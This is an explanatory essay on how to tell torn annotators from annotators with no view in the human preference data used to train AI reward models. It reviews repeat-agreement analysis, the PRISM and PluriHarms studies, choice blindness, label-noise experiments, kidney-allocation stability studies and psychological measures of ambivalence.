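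Repeated questions thus reveal disagreement between people, but they do not separate the torn group from the other two. Saravanan and colleagues express the same idea by subtracting how often one annotator disagrees with herself from how often two different annotators disagree, which gives exactly τ/2. In the divided group, different people disagree half the time and nobody changes answers, so the result is 0.5. In the other groups, both rates are 0.5, so the result is zero.

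The method is also insensitive to weak leanings. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time has a repeat agreement of only 0.52, and a researcher would need roughly 2,500 repeated comparisons to be reasonably confident that they weren't guessing. Even someone who chooses A 80% of the time has a repeat agreement of only 0.68.

Different mixtures of people can produce the same repeat agreement, which bears on Converse's conclusion. His figure of 13 in 20, or 65%, fits a public in which 30% never waver and 70% guess. It fits equally well if nobody is firm and nobody guesses. If half the people lean toward each side, and everyone picks the side they favor about 77% of the time, they would also repeat their answers 65% of the time. Their answers in the first interview would predict those in the third as well as their answers in the second would, because their leanings never change.

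A third interview would not distinguish these two descriptions, since under both of them 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. A fourth would begin to separate them, because about 39% of people would give the same answer all four times if the public has a hard core, compared with about 36% if the public leans. Converse inferred from the pattern he saw that large numbers of people had no opinion, but the pattern could therefore have come from people in inner conflict, as Zaller and Feldman's theory would suggest.

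### When a steady answer misleads

The torn group in the example resamples its considerations, but a torn annotator may use another rule. An annotator with a credence of 0.55 that honesty comes first and 0.45 that kindness does might always follow the view he thinks more likely. He would then choose A every time and have a repeat agreement of 1. If all 100 torn annotators had these credences and followed this rule, A would win by 100 to 0. If half of them had the opposite credences, their labels would match the firmly divided group's on both rounds. Neither the labels nor the repeats would show that everyone was close to changing sides.

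An annotator with no view can look equally steady if she follows a shortcut. Suppose every annotator without a view picks the left-hand answer, and the interface puts A on the left for half of them. Their first-round choices split 50–50. If each annotator sees the same layout again, repeat agreement is 1, and the group looks firmly divided. If the interface swaps the answers for everyone, repeat agreement falls to 0, which a stable moral view would not produce, so swapping positions is an easy way to detect the shortcut.

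Swapping the positions of the two answers would not catch someone who always picks the longer one, because each answer keeps its length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that human annotators prefer longer answers even when quality is equal. If the answer that urges telling the truth happens to be longer, a person with no view on deathbed honesty could choose it every time. A researcher would have to lengthen the other answer without changing its advice to expose this habit.

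Memory can also make an annotator's answers look steadier than her views are. If she sees the same pair twice in one working day, she may remember her first choice and repeat it, which is much less likely after a two-year gap like Converse's. But she may also give two different answers because she thought about the question in between and formed a view.

These cases make it risky to clean a dataset by repeat agreement alone. Ghafouri and colleagues, who measured inconsistency in two real feedback datasets, propose excluding or downweighting labels from annotators who lack a preference, and treat low repeat agreement as one sign of this. A filter based on that sign alone would also remove many torn annotators, whose reasons might be worth having, and would keep an indifferent annotator who always clicks on the longer answer.

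### Looking for types of annotators across many questions

Even comparisons of many different pairs of answers can fail to reveal what kinds of annotators there are, such as people who put honesty first across a range of questions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this can happen even with unlimited annotators if each contributes a single two-way choice.

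In this model, every annotator attaches a weight to each feature of an answer, such as its honesty or kindness. The answer's score for that annotator is the weighted sum of its features, and the annotator chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The researcher knows the features but not the weights, and wants to learn how the weights vary across the population.

One example is enough to prove this. Suppose half the annotators have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first group chooses A with 98% probability, the second chooses it with 2% probability. The two probabilities sum to 1 for every pair, so the average is always 50%, whatever the weights are. A population divided over honesty therefore produces the same data as one divided over politeness, or one whose weights are all zero, in which everyone guesses.

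The same algebra applies to populations that are not evenly split. Suppose that 60% of annotators have one set of weights and 40% have the opposite set. If the first type chooses A with probability q, the overall share choosing A is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2q. If instead 20% have the first set of weights and the other 80% guess at random, the share is 0.2q + 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 0.4 + 0.2q. The two populations therefore produce the same distribution of single labels on every pair, even though 40% of the first disagree with the majority and 80% of the second have no view.

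*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal even the average score that annotators give an answer. Suppose three-quarters of annotators score A one point above B, and the rest score B five points above A. About 55% of the labels will favor A, although B's average score is half a point higher. The percentage would be the same if every annotator scored A 0.2 points above B.

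*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* repeats the result about annotator types but credits it to "Qin et al.", although its reference list gives the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues. It also says that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to recover the types. The original paper shows that many varied two-way choices from each person would also suffice in principle, but the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of features. The proof also assumes that each person's choice probabilities are known, and these cannot be determined from one click per pair.

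How far the result applies depends on who gives the feedback. Chidambaram and colleagues regard one choice per person as close to real conditions. That seems fair for members of the public who occasionally rate a chatbot's reply, but it is less true of professional annotators. The roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT each made many comparisons, so their data could reveal much more about them, but only if the developer kept a record of who made each comparison.

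The other remedy is to ask each person to choose among three answers. For this, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that Jeremy Fox and other economists published in 2012. It requires, among other things, that the answers' features vary widely enough and that the weights people give those features are unrelated to which answers they see. A third answer helps in the example of the dying relative. Suppose answer C advises telling the truth only if the relative asks. If one type of annotator scores A, C and B at 2, 0 and −2, and the other type reverses those scores, each type picks its favorite about 87% of the time and the compromise about 12%. In an evenly split population, A and B each receive about 44% of the choices and C about 12%, whereas guessers would choose each answer a third of the time.

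Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three artificial personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. Models trained on choices between two phrases predicted the opposed personalities' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With three phrases, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both. Models trained with knowledge of each user's personality reached about 76%, so adding a third option recovered only part of the missing information.

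Three-way choices still leave some of the states indistinguishable. An annotator whose weights are all zero chooses at random from any set, whether she has no view or judges every answer equal. One choice per person also cannot show whether the weights differ between people or vary within each person. If torn annotators each gave honesty more weight on some days and kindness on others, as a group they would produce the same three-way choices as people with fixed and opposing priorities.

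## What repeated and reworded questions show about existing feedback data

Repeating a question is the simplest way to check whether annotators stand by their labels, but repeats alone can't tell an annotator who is torn from one who has no view. Few feedback datasets allow this check, because the same person seldom rates the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets in which they could look for repeats or near-repeats.

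### Near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's scores for language models' answers in conversation. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to help with each of 150 requests. The scale ran from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). Everyone rated every request once, in random order. Both datasets hold scores instead of forced choices, and a person's score can shift a lot without changing which of two answers she would pick.

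Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, all but one of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator gave different scores to different answers, which may have been correct. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on how the pairs are counted. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cutoff and classes 55% of them as inconsistent. The paper's average difference of 23.7 points for its 683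 pairs fits this higher rate better. If four-fifths of those pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average.

The 36% rate from PluriHarms has a different problem because it includes expected differences in ratings. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the 673 observations come from seven pairs of related requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent and expected people to rate one request as more harmful in the other four. The rate counts every difference of 15 points or more, in either direction. The paper's breakdown implies that in 106 of the 240 cases counted, the annotator had rated the request expected to be more harmful more than 15 points higher.

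A stricter count leaves 78 observations, or 11.6%. In 47 of them, a person's scores for two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the person rated the milder request more than 15 points higher than the worse one.

### What the 44 exact repeats were

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM data to 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted these cases into four categories: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, *measurement artifacts* (caused by confusion about the task or careless reading) and *genuine preferences* (real attitudes, though perhaps not yet firm).

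| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Artifact | Genuine preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

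One annotator scored a model's friendly offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. They classed scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that merely repeated the prompt as an artifact. The one example they classed as a genuine preference was a person's scores of 63 and 85 for an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good.

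For each case, the coder recorded the type of content, the quality of the answer, how extreme the scores were, and whether different standards would favor different scores. The coder usually classified a case as a non-attitude if no one could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content, and as a constructed preference if several defensible standards favored different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues take the close match between content and category as evidence that their categories capture something real. They say that content informed each decision but did not determine it. But two of the five criteria are about the type of content, so content and category would match closely even if the annotators' states of mind were unrelated to the content.

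The procedure therefore has almost no way of finding a person who has no view on a moral question. Suppose the annotator who has never thought about deathbed honesty scores an answer 80 one week and 40 the next. She would count as having constructed a preference, because other people find plenty to weigh in the question. Converse, by contrast, used the idea of non-attitudes for people who had no opinion on policy questions that mattered a great deal to others. A score for a greeting that jumps from 10 to 100, meanwhile, may come from someone who does have a view. She may think that all polite greetings are equally good and not care where she puts the slider. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores, and that their labels are interpretations.

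All 44 cases are in the sample because their scores were far apart, and the analysis leaves out the repeats that people scored consistently. The 25 non-attitudes are therefore 57% of the sample, but this also can't be read as their share of all feedback. Only four cases concern moral or political questions, far too few to estimate anything about moral judgments.

### Changing the words or the task

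PluriHarms also had annotators judge the harm of reworded requests. Both requests in one equivalent pair ask how to make a nuclear reactor dangerous. The first asks for steps to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms, and the second asks for a plan to raise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. About 24% of annotators scored the two more than 30 points apart, and one annotator gave them 100 and 0.

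Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such gaps as constructed preferences, because the annotator responded to the wording and not to the request. That may be right, but the average score also fell from 80 for the first version to 65 for the second, so most people who changed their scores moved them in the same direction. Someone who knows little about reactors could easily read the first request as sabotage and the second as an engineering problem. Their moral view would be the same both times, and only their understanding of the facts would differ.

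Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the 31 scores in the unexpected direction as non-attitudes, since no coherent set of values would produce them. This is convincing for the person who gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic one. It is less convincing for a pair about self-injury. One version asks which household items people misuse and adds that the user wants to avoid the risks, while the other gives no such reason. About 11% of annotators rated the version with the reason as clearly more harmful. An annotator who suspected that the reason was a pretext could have chosen that rating deliberately. A single researcher decided which request in each pair was worse, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may have had unusual values.

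Changing the task can matter as much as changing the wording. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's feedback dataset in two formats. In one, the students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer or said they preferred neither. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, a student's judgments in the two formats matched 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' judgments matched on the choice task (59%).

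Outright reversals, in which a student preferred one answer in the first format and the other answer in the second, were much rarer, at 12% of cases. In the remaining 28%, the student had a preference in one format and none in the other. Many of these preferences were probably weak, and a forced choice would have recorded all of them as A or B. Most of the comparisons that divided the students in one format did not divide them in the other. A developer who removes "ambiguous" items may therefore be removing items that are ambiguous only in the format used.

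### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. If that is right, inconsistent annotators pull the dataset toward permissiveness as well as adding random error.

The comparison uses a new measure, the *inconsistency ratio*. Three language models assigned the requests to themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five requests, the researchers divided the variance of that person's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of the same person's scores. A ratio of 1 means that the scores within a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. Most annotators had ratios below 1, which suggests that their ratings had some structure.

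The ratio increases when an annotator's scores vary more across the requests in a theme. Li and colleagues designed those requests to run from harmless to dangerous, so despite its name, the ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer to the same question. An annotator who gives a low score to a question about gun laws and a high score to a request for smuggled guns is right to distinguish them, but doing so increases her ratio. One who gives everything in the theme about 90 has a very low ratio.

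Another problem is that scores close to 100 have little room to vary. Suppose a lenient annotator gives the five requests in one theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and gives five milder requests 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict annotator sees the same differences between requests but would score each one 40 points higher. Since the scale stops at 100, she gives the first five 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the milder five 40 to 80. The cap alone makes her look far more consistent on the first theme, with a ratio below a twentieth compared with about a quarter for the lenient annotator.

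Dividing by each person's baseline is meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale. This works if all of a person's scores are compressed equally, but in the example only the scores for the harsher theme are compressed. If the milder requests form a separate theme, the strict annotator looks *less* consistent there, so the overall effect depends on the mix of themes. Ghafouri and colleagues do not discuss this ceiling effect, which could account for part of the strong correlation (−0.65) they found between the ratio and the average harm rating. Finding out how much would require a measure based on true repeats.

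The severity gap also affects the result that has attracted the most attention, which is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether the score was above 50. Compared with votes from the whole pool, the label flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them, or it may be a percentage of fewer than 150 prompts.

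Some flips are unavoidable, whatever the exact figure. A group that scores 13 points higher will push borderline requests past 50, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests. Small samples also flip labels by chance. If 55% of all annotators would call a request harmful, a majority of a random panel of five will vote the other way about 41% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many labels flip when a random half of the annotators is removed, which would be a useful comparison. It also doesn't show whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Whether developers should exclude these annotators is partly a moral question.

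### Inattention and richer noise models

Carelessness could explain many of these inconsistencies, but probably not all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and handle clear items reliably, and that they vary with content and wording, which random lapses would not. However, the catch questions that Li and colleagues describe were part of a moral questionnaire that came before the 150 ratings, so passing them doesn't show that people stayed attentive while rating. People may also pay less attention to some kinds of content, in which case carelessness would vary with content too. For example, greetings account for 18 of the 25 non-attitudes in PRISM, and a hurried annotator has little reason to slow down for them.

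Another objection is that statisticians already have tools for unreliable answers, such as versions of the Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four categories need different treatment, and that one noise model with more parameters would not distinguish them. A response with no information about values is different from one that is informative as long as the wording stays fixed. This is a good reply to models that only add a reliability score, since a torn annotator and a guesser could get the same score. A more elaborate model could represent the two separately, but it would need data in which they behave differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also reply that the errors lean toward permissiveness, but this depends on the disputed link with severity.

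They also recommend collecting better data by repeating about 5% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, which would add roughly $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. They acknowledge that this would identify annotators who respond at random but would not separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

### When annotators defend the answer they rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when their choice has been switched. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to justify it. On four trials per person, they instead saw the *rejected* answer and were told they had selected it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch *choice blindness*.

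Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which was short and muddled, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

It is tempting to conclude that these people had no view, but the justifications don't support that. Wu used language models to trace each one to its source and then checked the results:

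| Justification | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Drew on the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Drew on the answer shown after the swap | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

In more than a third of the trials, people didn't object to the swap but gave reasons that fitted their real choice. Some may have remembered what they liked without reading the new page closely. Others may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine participants who never objected to a swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

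A participant could have a preference and still miss the swap, because noticing it also takes memory and attention. The page showed one answer, without its A or B label or the alternative beside it, and participants had little reason to expect a trick. Someone whose opinion was that both answers were equally good could also accept the swap. The 42 justifications based on the swapped answer are the best evidence that people can construct reasons for a choice they never made. But an annotator who was torn between the two answers could do this easily, since she already knows the case for the other side.

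Strong moral views don't guarantee that people will notice a swap either. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a survey on moral issues. The participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and some defended the opposite of what they had said. That detection rate is still much higher than 9%, so annotators comparing answers on a serious moral question may notice more than one swap in ten.

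The 91% is also not an error rate for feedback data, because Wu made the swap after the participant had chosen, and ordinary annotation platforms don't swap anything. The experiment shows that asking annotators to explain their labels is a poor way to check whether the labels reflect a real view. Asking them to choose again after the swap might help, but earlier studies that Wu cites found that people's later choices can shift toward the option they were told they had picked.

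### What bad labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10% to 50% of the training pairs. In a model with 86 million parameters, swapping about 16% of pairs halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it took about 33%. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer barely changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of pairs were swapped and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

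The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain how label noise can go undetected. If 80% of labels favor answer A over answer B, the fitted score gap is ln(80/20), or 1.39. Flipping a random fifth of the labels reduces A's share to 68% and the gap to 0.75. A still scores higher, so a test that checks only which answer wins doesn't detect that the gap has nearly halved.

The same arithmetic applies when annotators have no view and guess. A coin flip changes a label only half the time, so swapping 16% of labels does as much damage, on average, as having annotators guess about a third of them. Swapping 50% is equivalent to making every label a guess. The small model trained on those labels still gave orderly scores, but they tended to rise with the length of the answer. Wu used the corrupted models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt, then judged the picks with a model trained on the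 original labels. With 50% of labels swapped, picking by score was no better than picking at random, even though the corrupted model scored its picks higher as it had more answers to choose from.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps in one test and on the 30% with the smallest gaps in another. Errors on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while errors on the clear pairs left most of it intact. The small model reversed 40% of the uncorrupted model's preferences when the close pairs were swapped and 23% when the clear pairs were. Wu attributes this to the model learning disproportionately from close pairs. Training makes smaller adjustments when the model already gives the labeled choice a high probability. A correct label produces an adjustment of only 0.05 if that probability is 95%, compared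 with 0.5 if it is 50%.

This explains why correct labels on close pairs are valuable, but it doesn't fully explain why wrong labels on them do more harm. A wrong label on the clear pair would produce an adjustment of 0.95 in the wrong direction. And if people were evenly split on the close pairs, swapping their labels would change nothing on average. The harm suggests that many pairs with similar scores were not toss-ups for the people who labeled them, so a small score gap is an unreliable sign that the annotator was undecided.

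Wu ran the test because AI judges in a related experiment accepted a false report of their choice more readily when their preference was weak. That result does not establish whether people miss more swaps on close pairs. Both reward models were also much smaller than those in commercial use, and the larger one tolerated more errors.

### Repeated choices about who gets a kidney

These datasets contain little that is plainly moral. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked survey participants, not AI annotators, which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in factors such as years of life gained, dependents and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The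 researchers changed the patients' positions and the order of the details to make repeats harder to recognize. Of the 82 people who signed up, 52 gave enough answers to analyze.

The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person picked their more frequent choice. The minimum is 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would average about 59%. Average stability was above 99% on three pairs with an obvious answer and between 86% and 88% on three controversial pairs. Given how much stability varied from person to person, two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would match about 80% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

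So most participants were not guessing, and most of their disagreement persisted. On one controversial pair, the votes split 53% to 47%. Two people would disagree about such a pair about half the time, but one person asked twice would change her answer only about 19% of the time.

The changes look more like hesitation than indifference. When participants went against their usual choice on a controversial pair, they took longer, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. Their choices were also less stable when the weights researchers inferred from their other choices put the two patients close together. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two such patients might also alternate, and could be following a stable policy. Slow answers count somewhat against indifference, because a person who has already judged the patients equal has little to think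 about, but they don't rule it out.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, later found similar rates among 404 people who completed at least three sessions of kidney choices. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so most often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Participants who considered more of the patients' features also changed their answers more often, as one would expect if they felt the pull of more considerations.

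Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and checked whether its predictions changed from one session to the next. They split people at the median on both kinds of stability, which gave four groups. The 55 people in one group often changed their answers to repeated pairs but seemed to weigh the patients' features much the same way throughout. They resemble the torn annotator, who keeps the same considerations but reaches different answers. Another 153 were unstable in both respects and answered faster than the 55. They might have been changing their priorities, choosing carelessly or making up a new answer each time. The group sizes mean little, because a median split labels half the people unstable however steady they are.

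The instability also affected models trained on the choices. Models fitted to one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, errors also tended to increase with time since training. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even choices collected over several sessions can't show why an individual changed, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

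Interviews give an idea of what such reasons look like. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that some participants changed their minds about kidney allocation while explaining their views. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients began to count those hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Others said they needed more information, which might change their answer.

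## Measurements that separate inner conflict from the absence of a view

Repeated choices can show that a person wavers, but not whether she has reasons on both sides or on neither. To find out, a researcher has to record something besides the choice. Psychologists who study attitudes have long worked on this problem, and some of their methods would fit into an annotation interface. Their evidence comes from students and survey participants, so it may not carry over fully to paid annotators.

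### Rating the good and the bad separately

People can choose the midpoint of a scale from "very bad" to "very good" for opposite reasons. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, give the example of pecan pie. Someone who loves the taste but worries about the calories may mark the middle to reflect both feelings, and someone who has no feelings about pie will mark it too.

This ambiguity has affected psychologists' materials. Researchers took some pictures in a widely used set of photographs to be neutral because people had rated them near the middle of such a scale. When people later rated the good and the bad in these pictures separately, they reported both. Hahn, Buttlar and colleagues (2024) note in *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* that even pictures of a hammer, a chair and a mug produced mixed reactions.

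The remedy of asking two questions instead of one goes back to Kaplan's work in 1972. People first think only about the good aspects of something and rate how good they are, and then do the same for the bad aspects. Both scales start at "not at all". Researchers combine the two ratings, P for positive and N for negative, into a score for inner conflict. The most common formula is the *Griffin index*:

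(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average strength of the two reactions, and the second subtracts the gap between them. On scales from 1 to 5, the index runs from −1 to 5:

| Good | Bad | Good minus bad | Griffin index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

A two-sided scale would record the first three people as neutral, while the index gives them 5, 3 and 1. But the index alone doesn't identify people who have no reaction, because someone who leans moderately toward "good", with ratings of 4 and 2, gets the same score as someone who feels nothing. So researchers need to keep both ratings as well as the index.

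Kaplan's own formula depends only on the weaker of the two ratings, so ratings of 5 and 2 get the same conflict score as ratings of 2 and 2. The Griffin index gives them 0.5 and 2. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, compared these two formulas with four others. One hundred German students each read four traits of an imaginary fellow student, zero to four of which were bad. All six formulas gave their highest average scores when two traits were good and two were bad. The Griffin index correlated most strongly (0.62) with how mixed the students said their feelings were, though this leaves more than half the variation unexplained. Every student had read four strongly good or bad traits, so the results can't show how well the index identifies people who have no view.

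### Asking about the dying relative

An annotation interface could ask how strong the reasons are for telling the relative the painful family truth, and how strong the reasons are for staying silent. If it asked how good each answer was, rather than about the advice in it, an annotator with no view on the moral question might rate both answers highly because they are clear and considerate.

The torn annotator might rate both sets of reasons 5, and the annotator with no view might rate both 1. Their ratings would differ sharply even if both had clicked A. The convinced annotator might give 5 and 4 if she also feels the pull of kindness. Her index of 3.5 would be high even though she has no doubts, because the index measures inner conflict, not uncertainty.

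The interface would therefore need a third question about how sure the annotator is of the choice. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* supports measuring both conflict and certainty. Among registered voters in Florida, the relationship between conflict and the stability of opinions on abortion depended on how certain the voters were.

The annotator who judges the answers equal could give any matching pair of ratings. If he thinks strong reasons on each side balance exactly, he will give 5 and 5, as the torn annotator does. The ratings reflect what a person has weighed, and the two may have weighed the same things but reached different conclusions.

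Careless answers are another problem. An annotator who leaves both sliders in the middle gets an index of 3 and looks moderately conflicted. One who picks both ratings at random averages 1.4. An annotator with no view may also borrow reasons from the two answers she has just read and report a conflict she didn't have when she started. Asking for the ratings before she reads the answers would avoid this, but it would make her think about the question and might change her label. A researcher could ask half the annotators before and half after, and compare the results.

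Even careful people don't always report their inner conflict accurately. Schneider and Schwarz mention that people sometimes exaggerate it on controversial topics to make a good impression.

### Tracking the mouse

*The path of ambivalence* (Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2015) looked for signs of conflict in how people moved a computer mouse. Participants clicked a button at the bottom of the screen, saw a word or picture, and moved the cursor to "positive" or "negative" in the top corners. Software recorded the cursor's position about 70 times a second. If a participant felt drawn to the other answer along the way, the path should bend toward it. The researchers measured this pull as the largest distance between the actual path and a straight line from its start to its end, on a screen scaled to 2 units wide and 1.5 high.

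| Participants | Items expected to cause conflict | Pull, conflicted items | Pull, one-sided items | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 students | Abortion, organ donation, euthanasia, alcohol | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 38 students | Pictures of beer, a hamburger, chocolate, fries | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 45 students | Words for the same foods and for three of the topics | 0.48 | 0.19 | 1.24 |

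The effect size is the average within-person difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.88 means that about 81% of people show more pull on conflicted items than on one-sided ones. An effect of 0.48 corresponds to about 68% of people, and 1.24 to about 89%.

In the third experiment, the pull averaged 0.70 for the moral topics (abortion, euthanasia and organ donation), compared with 0.26 for the conflicted foods. This is encouraging for using the method on moral comparisons. However, pull correlated with people's own reports of conflict at 0.40 in the second experiment and 0.34 in the third, but not at all in the first. The method therefore seems better at comparing topics than at identifying which individuals are conflicted.

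The one-sided items were words such as "holiday" and "abuse" and foods such as apples, on which people have clear opinions. Neutral items could have produced curved paths too, because it is hard to call something positive or negative when it is neither. Mouse tracking would then detect difficulty or uncertainty in general, rather than conflict specifically. Schneider and Mattes (2021) tested this in *Mix is different from nix* by having 250 people judge neutral, conflicted and one-sided items. The paths for conflicted and neutral items differed distinctly, so mouse tracking can separate inner conflict from neutrality.

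Finding an item neutral is not quite the same as having no view on a moral question. A person who finds a toaster neither good nor bad has an opinion about toasters, and reaches it easily. An annotator who has never thought about deathbed honesty may find the question hard and the forced choice awkward. An experiment could test whether her path would look like the paths for neutral items by asking people beforehand which moral questions they had considered.

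The setup would also need to change for annotation. Schneider and colleagues excluded responses that took longer than three seconds, but an annotator may spend a minute reading two long answers and decide before touching the mouse. An interface could let her read both answers before showing a short question with "tell" and "stay silent" in opposite corners. Even then, much of the conflict might be over before the recording began.

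### Does information make answers more predictable?

In *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (1997), the political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm look for inner conflict in survey answers that people gave only once. They distinguish two reasons why such answers are hard to predict. People may be uncertain, in which case learning more should make their answers more predictable. Or they may be ambivalent because the choice involves values they cannot measure against each other, which Alvarez and Brehm hold that more information cannot change.

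They had introduced the statistical model for testing this idea in a 1995 paper on abortion. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, write it as follows:

P(yes) = Φ(xβ / exp(zγ))

Here x stands for the influences that push a person toward yes or no, such as religion, and β for their weights. Together they give the person's lean. The denominator is the spread of the random influences on the answer. It depends on z, which includes measures of value conflict and information, and on their weights γ. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the ratio into a probability.

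With a lean of 1 and a spread of 1, the chance of a yes is 84%. It falls to 69% with a spread of 2 and to 60% with a spread of 4. The lean stays the same, but the answer becomes harder to predict. So a positive weight on value conflict means that conflicted people answer less predictably, and a negative weight on information means that informed people answer more predictably.

Alvarez and Brehm applied the model to seven survey questions about abortion. Value conflict had a statistically significant effect on the spread in five of them. Keele and Park suspected that the model makes such effects too easy to find, so they recalculated the margins of error by fitting it to 1,000 random resamples of the data. The effect remained significant in three questions. The effect of how much information people had was significant in only two, both before and after the correction. That weakly supports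 the idea that information doesn't settle a conflict of values, since the analysis could have missed a real effect.

Keele and Park also raise the more basic objection that yes-or-no answers cannot separate a larger spread from a weaker lean. Suppose 84% of people without a value conflict say yes, compared with 60% of people with one. The conflicted people may have the same lean and four times the spread, or the same spread and a quarter of the lean. Both descriptions predict the same answers. The spread may also lie between people rather than within each person, since a group firmly split 60 to 40 for reasons the survey didn't measure would look the same. Repeated answers could rule out this last possibility, but Alvarez and Brehm's method was designed for people who answer once.

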